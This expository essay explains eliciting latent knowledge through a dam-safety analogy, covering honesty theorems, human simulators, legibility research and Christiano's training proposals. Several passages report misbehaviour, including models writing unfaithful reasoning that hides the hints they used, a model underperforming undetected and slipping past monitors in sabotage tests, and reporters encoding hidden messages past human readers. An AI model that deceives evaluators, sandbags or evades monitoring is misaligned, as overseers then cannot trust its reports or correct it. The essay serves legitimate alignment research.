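- from the answer and the judgement to the score

No arrow runs from the crack to the score because nobody can see the crack. The score is 1 if the system's answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. A system that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator. This is a broader name for the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a machine, such as a program that checks answers against a gauge.

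The theorems concern "robustly capable" systems, meaning systems that get the highest possible expected score in every set of circumstances considered. Friedl and colleagues call each set of circumstances a distribution. Ordinary operation of the dam is one distribution, and operation with a jammed gauge is another.

Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The proof works like the jammed gauge example. The answer "below the limit" earns a point and "above the limit" earns none, so a system must say "below" to get the highest possible score. A system this capable also has an accurate world model, so its own best guess is "above", and it gives an answer it believes is false.

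If the system gives a single answer, this result requires the inspectors to be misled more than half the time. Suppose the water is certainly above the limit. If the jammed gauge misleads the inspectors 40% of the time, their most likely verdict is still "above", so the honest answer still scores best. At 60%, it no longer does. A system that reports probabilities is affected by even occasional errors. If the engineers train it with a proper scoring rule on the inspectors' labels, it learns the probability that the inspectors will say "above". When the gauge misleads them 40% of the time, it will report 60%, even if its own model of the world puts the probability that the water is above the limit at 100%.

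Theorem 5.1 also has limited implications for the crack, because its proof shows only that the system repeats the evaluator's mistakes in the circumstances that training covered. The patched translator repeats those mistakes too, but it could be honest about everything else.

Lemma 1 deals with circumstances that training did not cover. Suppose two objectives, one intended and one not, call for exactly the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere. During training, a system that pursues the unintended objective everywhere does as well as any system could on the intended one. If the training method may produce any system that does this well, it may produce this one, which will behave badly in the new circumstances. Friedl and colleagues call this outcome goal misgeneralisation.

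Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. It assumes that the evaluator never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some other circumstances. It compares two objectives, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. These reward the same answers in training, where the evaluator is always right, but different answers wherever the evaluator is wrong outside training. Even with perfect feedback, a method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce an evaluation simulator.

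Friedl and colleagues illustrate this risk with a system that judges whether computer code is correct. Engineers label only snippets they can check reliably, so all the labels are right. Someone then gives the system code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to find. A system that learned to recognise correct code will reject it, while one that learned to predict the engineers' verdict will approve it.

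### What the theorems assume

According to its abstract, the result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers training whose feedback depends only on the system's behavior. This restriction matters because a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers in training but compute them differently. Feedback based on a system's internal states might therefore distinguish them, and Friedl and colleagues suggest researching this. Such feedback would have its own errors, and a system could learn to satisfy a faulty check of its internal states just as it learns to satisfy a faulty inspector.

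Theorem 5.2 depends most heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent. By Definition 31, a training method is indifferent between two systems if it may produce either one, "for all the developers know". This covers a method that would always produce the direct translator, as long as the developers can't know that it would. Once we assume that training may produce any of the equally capable systems, the main thing left to prove is that an evaluation simulator is among them. The theorem makes that step precise, but it gives no reason to think real training is indifferent.

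The theorem also doesn't give the probability that a method will produce a direct translator. A method that produced one 999 times out of 1,000 would still lack a guarantee, and the theorem would still be true of it, but engineers might reasonably use it if they knew that figure. To estimate the figure, they would need questions that would fool an inspector but whose true answers they know. Without such questions, a thousand trained systems could all pass the same tests and the engineers would be no closer to knowing how many were direct translators.

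The assumption that the system and its developers share the same variables sets aside ontology mismatch, where the world model may contain nothing that corresponds to the human concept of a crack. Dropping the assumption would make honesty harder to achieve, and in some cases hard even to define, so it would not fix the training method. The same goes for their assumption that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which they describe as overly optimistic.

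Other assumptions limit the result more. The proof of Theorem 5.1 relies on Richens and Everitt's result about causal models, so the theorem applies only to the same kinds of environment as Theorem 4.1. Real systems also fall short of perfect capability. A system that is too weak to predict the inspectors' mistakes can't copy them, but this doesn't help anyone who wants a very capable system.

Removing a system's goals does not avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues use the word "agent" throughout, but state that their results apply equally to non-agentic systems such as LawZero's Scientist AI. A predictor that learned from inspectors' labels could predict the next label very accurately and still fail to report the crack.

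### Reasons to expect honest answers

Christiano argues for optimism on the grounds that the world model already contains an understanding of the situation, so translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions about it. If the labels are good, a translator will score well. One reader similarly wrote in a summary that "answer as well as you can" seems a much simpler rule than predicting what a person would say. A human simulator at the dam has to reconstruct an engineer's reasoning about gates, gauges and wet patches, even though the world model already contains the answers.

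The same summary listed reasons for doubt. The labels may contain errors, and a system that already predicts people can easily reuse that ability. A reporter might also translate faithfully but leave too much out. It could turn the gauge readings and pictures into terms that an engineer understands, then reason only from those. Every step would look honest, but the translation would lose the pattern in the drain readings, so the reporter would miss the crack.

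Christiano took neither side. He said he disagreed with the sceptics mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

Experiments show that training favors some solutions over others. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports tests in which a strong "student" model learned from labels supplied by a weaker "supervisor" model, much as a very capable system would learn from people. The researchers were surprised that the strongest students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did. If the same held for people and more capable systems, greater capability would make human simulators less likely.

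However, the researchers warned against relying on that comparison. They expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating human supervisors, and they suspected that a model that easily imitates its supervisor will generalize worse. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on a strong model's internal signals, using labels with different kinds of error. In one version, the weak supervisor used a subset of the strong model's own features, so the strong model could reproduce its mistakes perfectly. In another, the errors were random noise, which nothing could reproduce. A third version mixed the two. Besides the number of correct labels, the structure of the errors had a major effect on the results.

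*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) helps to explain why. It derives a bound on the errors of a student that learns from a weaker teacher, based on the idea that the student corrects the teacher's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making additional errors elsewhere. Suppose a small model can reproduce the inspectors' 200 errors about the jammed gauge only by giving wrong answers about 500 other water levels. Copying the errors would then make it match the inspectors' answers less often overall, so training would favour the truth. A system with a detailed model of the inspectors can reproduce the 200 errors and get everything else right, so this protection would disappear. The encouraging results may therefore come from students that were not yet good enough at predicting their teachers.

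*Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives more direct evidence about honesty. The researchers trained language models to admit wrong answers, with the wider aim of getting them to report hidden objectives. This honesty carried over to other situations, but how far depended on the training labels. One test used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. When the labels followed the real answers, the model had to admit errors it did not recognise, and most of the wider honesty disappeared. Much of it, though not all, returned when the labels followed the model's own beliefs instead.

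This supports the optimists in one respect, because training on a limited set of questions made models more honest on others, though no theorem guaranteed this. It also suggests that correct labels are not always best for teaching honesty. Suppose an inspector drills into the dam's embankment and finds a crack that left no trace in any reading. If he trains the reporter to answer "yes" when its world model predicts no crack, the label is true, but the training rewards the reporter for contradicting that model. To choose labels that teach honesty in such cases, the engineers would need to know what the world model predicts, which is what they were relying on the reporter to tell them.

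## Putting the model's predictions into human terms

A reporter that translates honestly can still give the engineers an answer they cannot use. Their question has to refer to something in the world model, the answer has to use words the way people do, and if the answer is long, the engineers have to be able to follow and check it. Friedl and colleagues set aside the first difficulty, ontology mismatch, but a world model trained in practice may develop its own concepts, because training rewards good predictions whether or not an engineer would recognise the concepts used to make them.

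### Two models of the same dam

Christiano described the problem formally in 2021. He gave a person's world model four parts, W = (S, P, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible histories, each a sequence of events, such as "a crack opens in March and the drain flow rises in April".
- P gives the probability of each history.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as gauge readings and camera pictures.
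- O states which observations each history would produce.

A function called Answer takes a question and a set of probabilities over histories, and returns a reply in ordinary language. An ideal engineer who sees the observations ω updates her probabilities and then applies Answer to the question q:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The system has a different model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). It receives the same observations, but its histories might consist of the water pressure and strain at millions of points in the clay, with no entry for a crack. To answer in human terms, it needs a map, c, from its own histories to the engineer's. For example, c might say that a history contains a crack if the strain jumps sharply across a surface at least a metre wide. The answer people want is then:

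IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Suppose one embankment in 100 has an internal crack. In the engineer's model, the faint pattern in the drain readings is noise, so she considers only the total flow, which is within limits. The flow is within limits in 99% of sound embankments and 50% of cracked ones, so her probability of a crack falls to about 0.5%. In the system's model, the pattern is evidence of a crack. A normal flow with this pattern occurs in 45% of cracked embankments and one in 2,000 sound ones, which makes the probability of a crack about 90%. The same readings therefore make HumanAnswer "almost certainly not" and IntendedAnswer "very probably".

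A human simulator infers the engineer's histories from what the gauges and cameras would show, without using c. Christiano feared that this method would be easier to learn than c, but he wasn't confident. Knowing c also reveals a lot about the engineer's model, so learning c might save effort elsewhere.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an unfinished working note from a week its author spent with Christiano, gives an example in which the whole world is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The AI knows every cell and every rule, but the human sees only how many cells are on in each 10⁷ by 10⁷ block, once every 10⁸ steps. He sorts what he sees into stable "still life", churning "soup" and small moving shapes called gliders.

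Suppose some soup keeps its cell count constant. The human would call it still life because the count never changes. A system that translates through the observations will also call it still life, even though the cells are churning in its own model. In the note, the desired answer is "soup", because soup can destroy a structure that the human is relying on still life to protect.

Christiano looked for a property that would distinguish c from the shortcut. Suppose someone has hacked the dam's camera to show a dry outer face. The shortcut translates this as "dry". If the hack were slightly worse and a corner of the fake picture flickered, an engineer would notice, and the shortcut would switch to "hacked". The correct map c gives "hacked" in both cases. So for small changes that people can describe, such as turning the camera a little to the left, making the change and then translating with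 c should give the same result as translating and then making the change. Christiano couldn't turn this into a training method, because the system would first have to learn what such a change corresponds to in its own model, and he saw no way to do that without going through the observations again.

The Game of Life note considers a similar test for the passage of time, in which the translated world should develop the way the human expects. A useless map can pass this test by describing every state as an empty grid, because an empty grid stays empty.

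### From temperature to questions without an answer

Some human concepts have an exact counterpart in a very different model. Suppose the world model tracks the molecules in the air above the dam, and an engineer asks for the temperature. For a gas that has settled down, physics supplies the map:

T = m × (average of v²) / 3k

Here m is the mass of a molecule, v is its speed and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the average squared speed of the nitrogen molecules is 252,000 m²/s², the formula gives 283 kelvin, or about 10 °C. The answer leaves out the speed of each molecule, which the engineer didn't ask about. The map stops working when the gas has not settled, such as in the first instant after a pipe bursts, because there may be no single temperature to report.

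"Is the dam safe?" is harder. Suppose the world model contains the stress at each point in the embankment and the strength of the clay there. The clay gives way where strength divided by stress falls below 1. The system still needs a convention for turning millions of ratios into a yes or no:

| Convention for "safe" | Value in the world model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The average ratio is at least 1.5 | 2.1 | Safe |
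| The ratio along the surface most likely to slide is at least 1.3 | 1.4 | Safe |
| The ratio along that surface is at least 1.5 | 1.4 | Not safe |
| No point has a ratio below 1 | 0.9, beside the crack | Not safe |

All four answers follow from the same stresses, and more accurate stresses would not show which convention the engineer had in mind. The reporter could learn the usual convention from engineering manuals, or it could state which one it used. If it instead picks whichever convention gives the answer people like in each case, it will mislead the engineers even though every answer is defensible. Christiano gives a medical example in which Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that won't make her ill, and someone asks whether she is sick. He would rather the system described the situation than answered yes or no.

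Other questions use a concept that matches nothing in the world model. Suppose the older engineers believe that an embankment gets "tired" with every flood and recovers when the reservoir is low, and they ask how tired the dam is. Pressure, moisture and strain all change during a flood, but no combination of them behaves like tiredness. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable value of a variable, and here there is no variable. The system could respond in three ways:

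| Response | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "About 40% tired." | Reports nothing in the world model and confirms a mistaken theory |
| Qualify | "Nothing I track behaves like tiredness. The next flood is more likely to breach the dam than the last one was, 3% against 2%." | Relies on a guess about what the engineers wanted to know |
| Decline | "I can't relate this question to anything I can estimate." | Withholds a useful forecast, and looks the same as evasion |

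The plain answer is dishonest even if every engineer in the control room would have said 40%. Declining is honest if the system really cannot relate the question to its model, but the engineers can't easily check this. A reporter rewarded for caution might decline whenever a translation was difficult. Qualifying is usually the best response because it corrects the mistaken theory and substitutes a question about something the engineers can observe. The system should make the substitution obvious so that the engineers can reject it if it isn't what they meant.

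The opposite mismatch occurs when the world model contains something that people have no word for. Nobody can ask about a property of wet clay that no engineer has thought of. Christiano came to think this was less serious than it sounds, because events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we do understand. Engineers can ask whether the dam will hold without knowing about the property.

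Christiano tested this view on harder cases. In one, tiny machines bias events in people's brains that everyone had assumed were random, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. In human terms, each event looks like noise, but a system that understands the bias could report that the events aren't random. The harm might also take decades to appear, while the system forecasts only a few weeks ahead. Christiano argued that a system able to cause or prevent such harm must do some reasoning about the long run, and people could ask about that reasoning. He called his view tentative, and it depends on people thinking to ask about the right consequences.

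Even a correct translation may sound absurd. In the Game of Life note, the human has no concept of a glider gun, a pattern that produces gliders indefinitely, and mistakes one for ordinary soup. The AI predicts that a billion gliders will come out of it, an outcome he gives almost no chance. At the dam, the system might correctly forecast a failure that no known mechanism would cause. If people train the reporter by marking down answers they find implausible, they will train it to withhold such warnings.

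### Answers that people can check

Even when a long answer uses the right words, the engineers may be unable to tell whether it is sound. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call reasoning "legible" if it is clear and easy to check. They first trained a language model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Eventually the solutions became largely unintelligible.

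In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. Legibility fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where people most need to catch mistakes.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large one, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. The verifier in their main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has two steps:

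1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from the prover, including those from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, but real networks only approximate this ideal.

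The sneaky solutions became subtler as training went on. In one of OpenAI's samples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The sneaky prover multiplied by five both times and got 75 for the father's age instead of 45. The verifier's next round of training included such tricks, so they stopped working and the prover had to find new ones.

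People also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge in later rounds, although no people were involved in the training. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and considerably more accurate. OpenAI reports that training with the game achieved about half of the accuracy gain that came from training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost half a legibility tax.

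Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and the verifier did not become more robust when it had as much compute as the prover. Rewarding the prover only for being convincing, with no assigned roles, did not measurably help human judges, although Kirchner and colleagues say this human test had design flaws. The study used only one fairly easy set of problems with known answers.

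Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to be correct, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. On a test set of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

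This division resembles that between a world model and a reporter, and it suggests that a system can write clearly without becoming less accurate. But Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people. They also note that the ordinary prover might have done better if it had been allowed to reason before writing its proof. Their measure of faithfulness covers only the final answer, so a translator could keep the answer, invent a completely new argument for it, and still count as faithful.

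Newer reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, differ widely in how useful those steps are to a weaker model. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They gave two small models the first few per cent of each text, then gradually more, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful steps, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came 11th of 12 for usefulness. Accuracy and readability can still go together, since Kimi-K2-Thinking came first for usefulness with an accuracy of 70%.

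Short texts weren't reliably better. OpenReasoning-32B's texts helped the small models more than Gemma-3-12B's did, although they averaged 5,716 tokens (pieces of words) and Gemma's averaged 686. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a concise text may omit steps that only a strong model can fill in. Their measure also gave some indication of whether weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it was less informative for texts that relied on facts.

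If the AI explains its answer about the crack at length, the engineers can check the arithmetic, but they can't check the factual claim that a certain pattern across thousands of readings usually means a crack. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit with faces, which people recognise easily without being able to explain how. Their game also needs known answers to train the verifier, so for the crack it would have to generalise from questions people have already settled.

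### Whether written reasoning reports the computation

A clear argument for the right answer may have nothing to do with how the system arrived at it. Kirchner and colleagues accept this, because they use "legibility" to mean that people can check a solution, regardless of how the model reasoned. Being able to check the solution is enough for a mathematical proof, but not when people have to rely on the system's judgement.

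Suppose the system forecasts a 30% chance of failure and gives as its reason that the drain flow has risen for nine days. An engineer inspects the flow meter, finds it broken and dismisses the forecast. If the forecast was really based on the pressure gauges, the false explanation has led the engineer to dismiss a good warning.

Language models often write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents easier to audit, summarises two results from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that such explanations can misreport the factors behind an answer. Lanham and colleagues found that an answer can stay the same when researchers cut the reasoning short or corrupt it, which suggests that the model didn't need those steps.

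In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models test questions with a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

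These percentages may exaggerate the problem. As Exame also reports, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even if they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. So a missing hint shows that an explanation is incomplete, but the rest of it may still describe steps that the model used. The omission would still mislead an engineer who needs to know about the pressure gauges.

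A model's written reasoning can help people notice bad behaviour even when it is incomplete. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including Bengio, recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this reasoning be monitored for signs that models intend to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design choices would affect it.

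In March 2026, OpenAI and university researchers reported on whether models could change their reasoning when instructed, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives success rates from 0.1% to 36.1%, mostly below 10%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", flagged that it had used the word and then used it four more times. These results are encouraging because a model that can't control its reasoning will have difficulty disguising it, although the reasoning may still be incomplete.

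By September, the evidence had become more worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

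An OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, described in the Russian business magazine Инк, found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out detailed intermediate steps. The study attributes this to design, training methods and the cost of computing as well as to greater ability. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and people can monitor it more easily, but it needs more computing power. In another design, which Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* calls recurrent depth, the model processes a question several times internally without writing out each pass.

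Developers also trained these models to succeed at tasks, but a pure predictor could give unfaithful explanations too. If people grade an explanation by how sensible it sounds, the reporter can get a top grade for citing the rising drain flow whether or not the world model used it. To trust the explanation, the engineers need to test whether the forecast depends on the drain flow, for example by replacing the flow readings with normal ones and seeing whether the 30% changes.

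### How much an answer can leave out

Every answer in human terms is a simplification, because c discards most of what the world model contains. Someone who asks for a temperature doesn't need the speeds of the molecules, but a short answer about the dam can leave out something that matters.

Suppose there is a one in three chance of heavy rain before Sunday. A dam has an 80% chance of failing if the rain comes and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance of failing is 30%. The answer "There is a 30% chance of failure" is honest, but it would be much more useful with one more sentence about the rain, because the engineers could learn a lot by waiting for Friday's weather forecast. On average, knowing whether it will rain would reduce their uncertainty about the dam from 0.88 bits to 0.43.

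Rounding a probability into words causes a different kind of loss. If the world model gives a dam a 30% chance of failing, and the engineers take the reporter's "unlikely" to mean 10%, they are as misinformed as if it had reported 10%. A reasonable test is therefore to compare the world model's probability with what listeners believe after hearing the answer. "Unlikely" passes if they take it to mean roughly 30%, but fails if the reporter can predict that they will take it to mean 10%, even though the dam is more likely to hold than fail.

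The same test applies to statements about causes, which can be true and still leave people with predictions that differ from the world model's. Suppose a crack, a blocked drain and a weak foundation all put a dam at risk, and repairing the crack alone would lower the chance of failure only from 30% to 25%. Engineers who are told only that "the dam is at risk because of a crack" will expect the repair to solve the problem.

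The right amount of detail depends on what people will do with the answer. A visitor to the dam may need only "don't go below the wall today", while the engineer who decides whether to evacuate needs the probabilities with and without rain. A system that gives the visitor the short answer is not hiding anything if it will give the longer one on request. But people can ask for more only if they suspect there is more, so a short answer should mention any omitted detail that could change their decision.

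## Training for honest answers where people cannot check

To get an honest answer about the crack, the engineers could change the training data, the way they grade answers, or the kind of reporter that training tends to produce. The impossibility theorems assume that feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, that evaluators make predictable mistakes, and that training may produce any of the systems that score equally well. Each change is meant to make at least one of these assumptions false.

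### Labelling harder questions

The simplest plan is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it also answers hard ones honestly. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Christiano and colleagues start with this plan, then look for ways to label harder questions correctly.

One way to train for honest answers where people cannot check is to have an engineer secretly damage a small test embankment and label its readings herself. The inspectors don't know what she did, so a reporter that imitates them would get some of her questions wrong, while a direct translator would get them right. But a more thorough human simulator could consider every kind of damage engineers know about, including kinds the inspectors overlook, and match all her labels. It would still miss a crack whose only sign is a drain pattern that no engineer understands.

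AI assistants could instead teach the engineers about such patterns. However, training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain it. Christiano and colleagues suggest protein folding as an example, since training a system to explain why a protein takes its shape could take many more resources than training one to predict the shape. They want a method that uses only slightly more resources than ordinary training, which might not be enough for people to learn everything the predictor has learned.

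A third idea, imitative generalization, is to search directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions of the readings. People would then use the improved model to label the data. But the model that predicts best might not include familiar concepts such as a crack, and then people could label only the readings.

All three methods reduce the number of situations in which the evaluator is wrong. But a single such situation removes the guarantee of honesty, so the engineers would still have to rely on training to favor the direct translator.

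### Christiano's three steps

In 2021 Christiano proposed a way to remove one reason training might select the human simulator over the direct translator. He used the rule lengths from his earlier illustration, 10,000 bits for a direct translator and 1,000 for a human simulator. If the world model takes N bits, the honest system takes N + 10,000 bits and the dishonest one takes N + 1,000.

The first step is to make honest answering pay for its own complexity. The system gets two output heads, one for the true answer and one for the answer a person would give. Christiano imagines choosing the system's parameters in two stages:

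1. Choose both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Choose the other half, including the people, and accept only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of carefully labelled questions.

The agreement condition saves bits because it rules out candidates. In the same way, anyone who already knows that a number is even needs one bit fewer to write it down. Suppose only one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people would use language correctly. The condition then saves 10,000 bits, and the total is:

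(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This takes as long a description as the human simulator does. A human simulator learns about people and gets its knowledge of language from them, whereas the two-headed system learns how language relates to the world and uses that to infer much of what people are like. Describing language therefore leaves less to describe about people.

Since the first step achieves only a tie, the second gives honesty an advantage by adding a more complex labelling process. At the dam, the simple process is to ask an inspector, and the complex one is an investigation with extra instruments, several engineers and AI assistance. The two heads must agree on a small set of questions that the inspector answers correctly. The first head must also match the answers to a larger set of questions, including ones like the question about the jammed gauge, where the investigation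 shows that the inspector was wrong.

Christiano supposes that predicting the investigation takes 2,000 bits, more than predicting the inspector, partly because a system can't easily simulate assistants as large as itself. Each head could learn to tell the truth, predict the inspector or predict the investigation:

| First head | Second head | Bits beyond the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Inspector | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
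| Truth | Investigation | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Truth | Truth | 10,000 |
| Investigation | Truth | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Investigation | Investigation | 2,000 |
| Investigation | Inspector | At least 2,000, less a saving that Christiano hopes is under 1,000 |
| Inspector | Any | Fails on the larger set |

The simplest pair of heads that fits the data has an honest first head, which the engineers would use to ask about the crack. Christiano admitted that this depends on somewhat heroic assumptions.

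The third step is to make the labels accurate enough that the system can't identify any errors in them. When an inspector overlooks a leak, the mistake favours a human simulator only if the system knows about the leak and can predict that the inspector will miss it. Christiano therefore suggested that people compare pairs of answers and record a judgement only when they are confident that one is better. They could also ask the system to explain how they might be wrong, and avoid collecting data while somebody is trying to mislead them. He had no complete method for this step.

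The first two steps challenge the premise that training does not favor one system over another when both score equally well. The third is meant to remove the learnable mistakes that would make honest answers score worse. Christiano thought the details were fairly unlikely to hold up in the long run, but he hoped the ideas would lead to a simpler method.

### Loopholes in the agreement test

Evan Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and listed its problems in a companion post, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Many arise because a system can enforce any condition through the agreement test, using only the bits needed to state that condition.

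For example, a human simulator could save bits by accepting only world models that don't contradict themselves. An honest system can use the same condition, but its savings from consistency and from agreement may overlap. Suppose consistency already determines 4,000 of the 10,000 bits about language. Agreement then saves only the remaining 6,000, and the honest system needs 4,000 more bits than the simulator. Hubinger suggests applying the conditions in several rounds, so that the description of the honest head can benefit from the earlier rounds.

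The training data cause a more serious version of this problem. A system could accept only world models that correctly predict one part of each training input from the rest. This condition might determine most of the world model, including its knowledge of language, in which case requiring agreement would save almost nothing. To fix this, Hubinger proposes testing agreement on all possible inputs instead of on the training data.

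People would give wrong answers to many of those inputs, so the test has to exclude questions that they can't be expected to understand. This creates a loophole that Hubinger calls "rocks for brains", in which the system chooses a model of people who understand nothing. Every question would then be excluded, so the heads would pass automatically and the saving would disappear. The patched proposal has this loophole, while the original has the problem with the data. Hubinger thought the loophole might be avoidable if somebody could define a large set of basic factual questions without referring to people.

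A system could also assume that people avoid situations where their answers would be complicated to describe, such as living for a million years. Hubinger discusses changing the training step so that a system gains nothing by simplifying the imagined world. In his formal version, this change favors the intended system by a factor of two, which may be too little. Another unresolved problem is that the calculation assumes that dividing a system between the two stages adds no complexity.

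One reader also objected that even if the method worked for closed questions like "Is there a crack?", it might not work for open ones like "How should we repair the dam?", because answering those honestly also requires choosing which true facts to mention. Christiano suggested that people could use honest answers to closed questions while they debate which answer to an open question is best.

### Penalising human simulators

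Christiano and colleagues' later report considers supplementing feedback on behaviour with penalties based on a reporter's parameters or on how it computes an answer. If these penalties worked, training would favour the honest reporter over the human simulator. For each penalty, the report gives a reason to expect it to be larger for the human simulator, then a case in which it wouldn't be.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might work | Counterexample |
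|---|---|---|
| Being complex | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only has to locate each concept | In a very large world model, locating the concepts may take even more rules |
| Taking a long time | A human simulator has to reason through the evidence, while a translator can look up a conclusion the predictor already reached | Human reasoning may be quick on the training questions, while searching a huge world model is slow |
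| Reading late stages of the prediction | The predictor works out the crack's effects before it produces the final readings | Sometimes what people will believe becomes clear before the truth does |
| Working with many predictors | A translator fits one predictor, while a human simulator needs only the predicted readings | A human simulator could recognise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

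A penalty on complexity fails if the gap between the world model and human concepts is wide enough. Suppose the human simulator always takes 5,000 bits, and the translator takes 1,000 bits for each layer between the world model and human concepts, such as going from strain at each point to clay, then to cracks. The penalty favours the translator if there are three layers, since it then takes 3,000 bits, but favours the human simulator if there are six, since the translator then takes 6,000.

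The penalty on time is more promising. The predictor has already done the difficult reasoning about the embankment, and a translator may be able to reuse it. The training questions would need to be hard enough for a human simulator to gain from switching to translation. Some hard questions don't help, since both reporters may fail to decode an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues left open whether this approach would work. They thought it might be stronger if combined with a penalty for answers that are inconsistent across inputs, as when a reporter recognises a hacked camera only if the fake picture flickers.

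Reading the prediction at an earlier stage can fail if someone tampers with the instruments before doing any damage. Suppose a saboteur rigs every gauge to show normal readings and will damage the dam only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has computed that the gauges are rigged, a reporter can infer that the inspectors will believe the dam is sound. If it stops there, it saves computation and answers "sound" without computing whether the saboteur damaged the dam.

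### Rewarding answers that vary

In early 2022 Christiano's Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals. The centre awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

One group of proposals would reward a reporter for giving different answers when the observations are the same. For example, several embankments might look identical to the inspectors while the world model represents some with a crack and some without. A human simulator would give the same answer for all of them, but a direct translator's answers would differ.

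But random answers vary too. Suppose the inspectors are evenly divided about whether these embankments have a crack, and 10% of the embankments do. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers and answer "crack" half the time. Each of its answers would carry one bit of variation, while a perfect direct translator's would carry only 0.47 bits, because nine out of ten would be "no crack". A reward for variation would therefore favour the random reporter, and the inspectors would find each of its answers plausible.

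Other entrants tried to reward useful variation by having a second AI use the reporter's answers for a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. This makes random answers less valuable, but the reporter can pass information to the second AI without telling people the truth. If each of 100 answers has two equally good wordings, the choice of wording can carry 100 bits. Restricting the wording prevents this, but the reporter might still encode information in details that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The centre regarded this as a more pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to proposals that failed only in this way.

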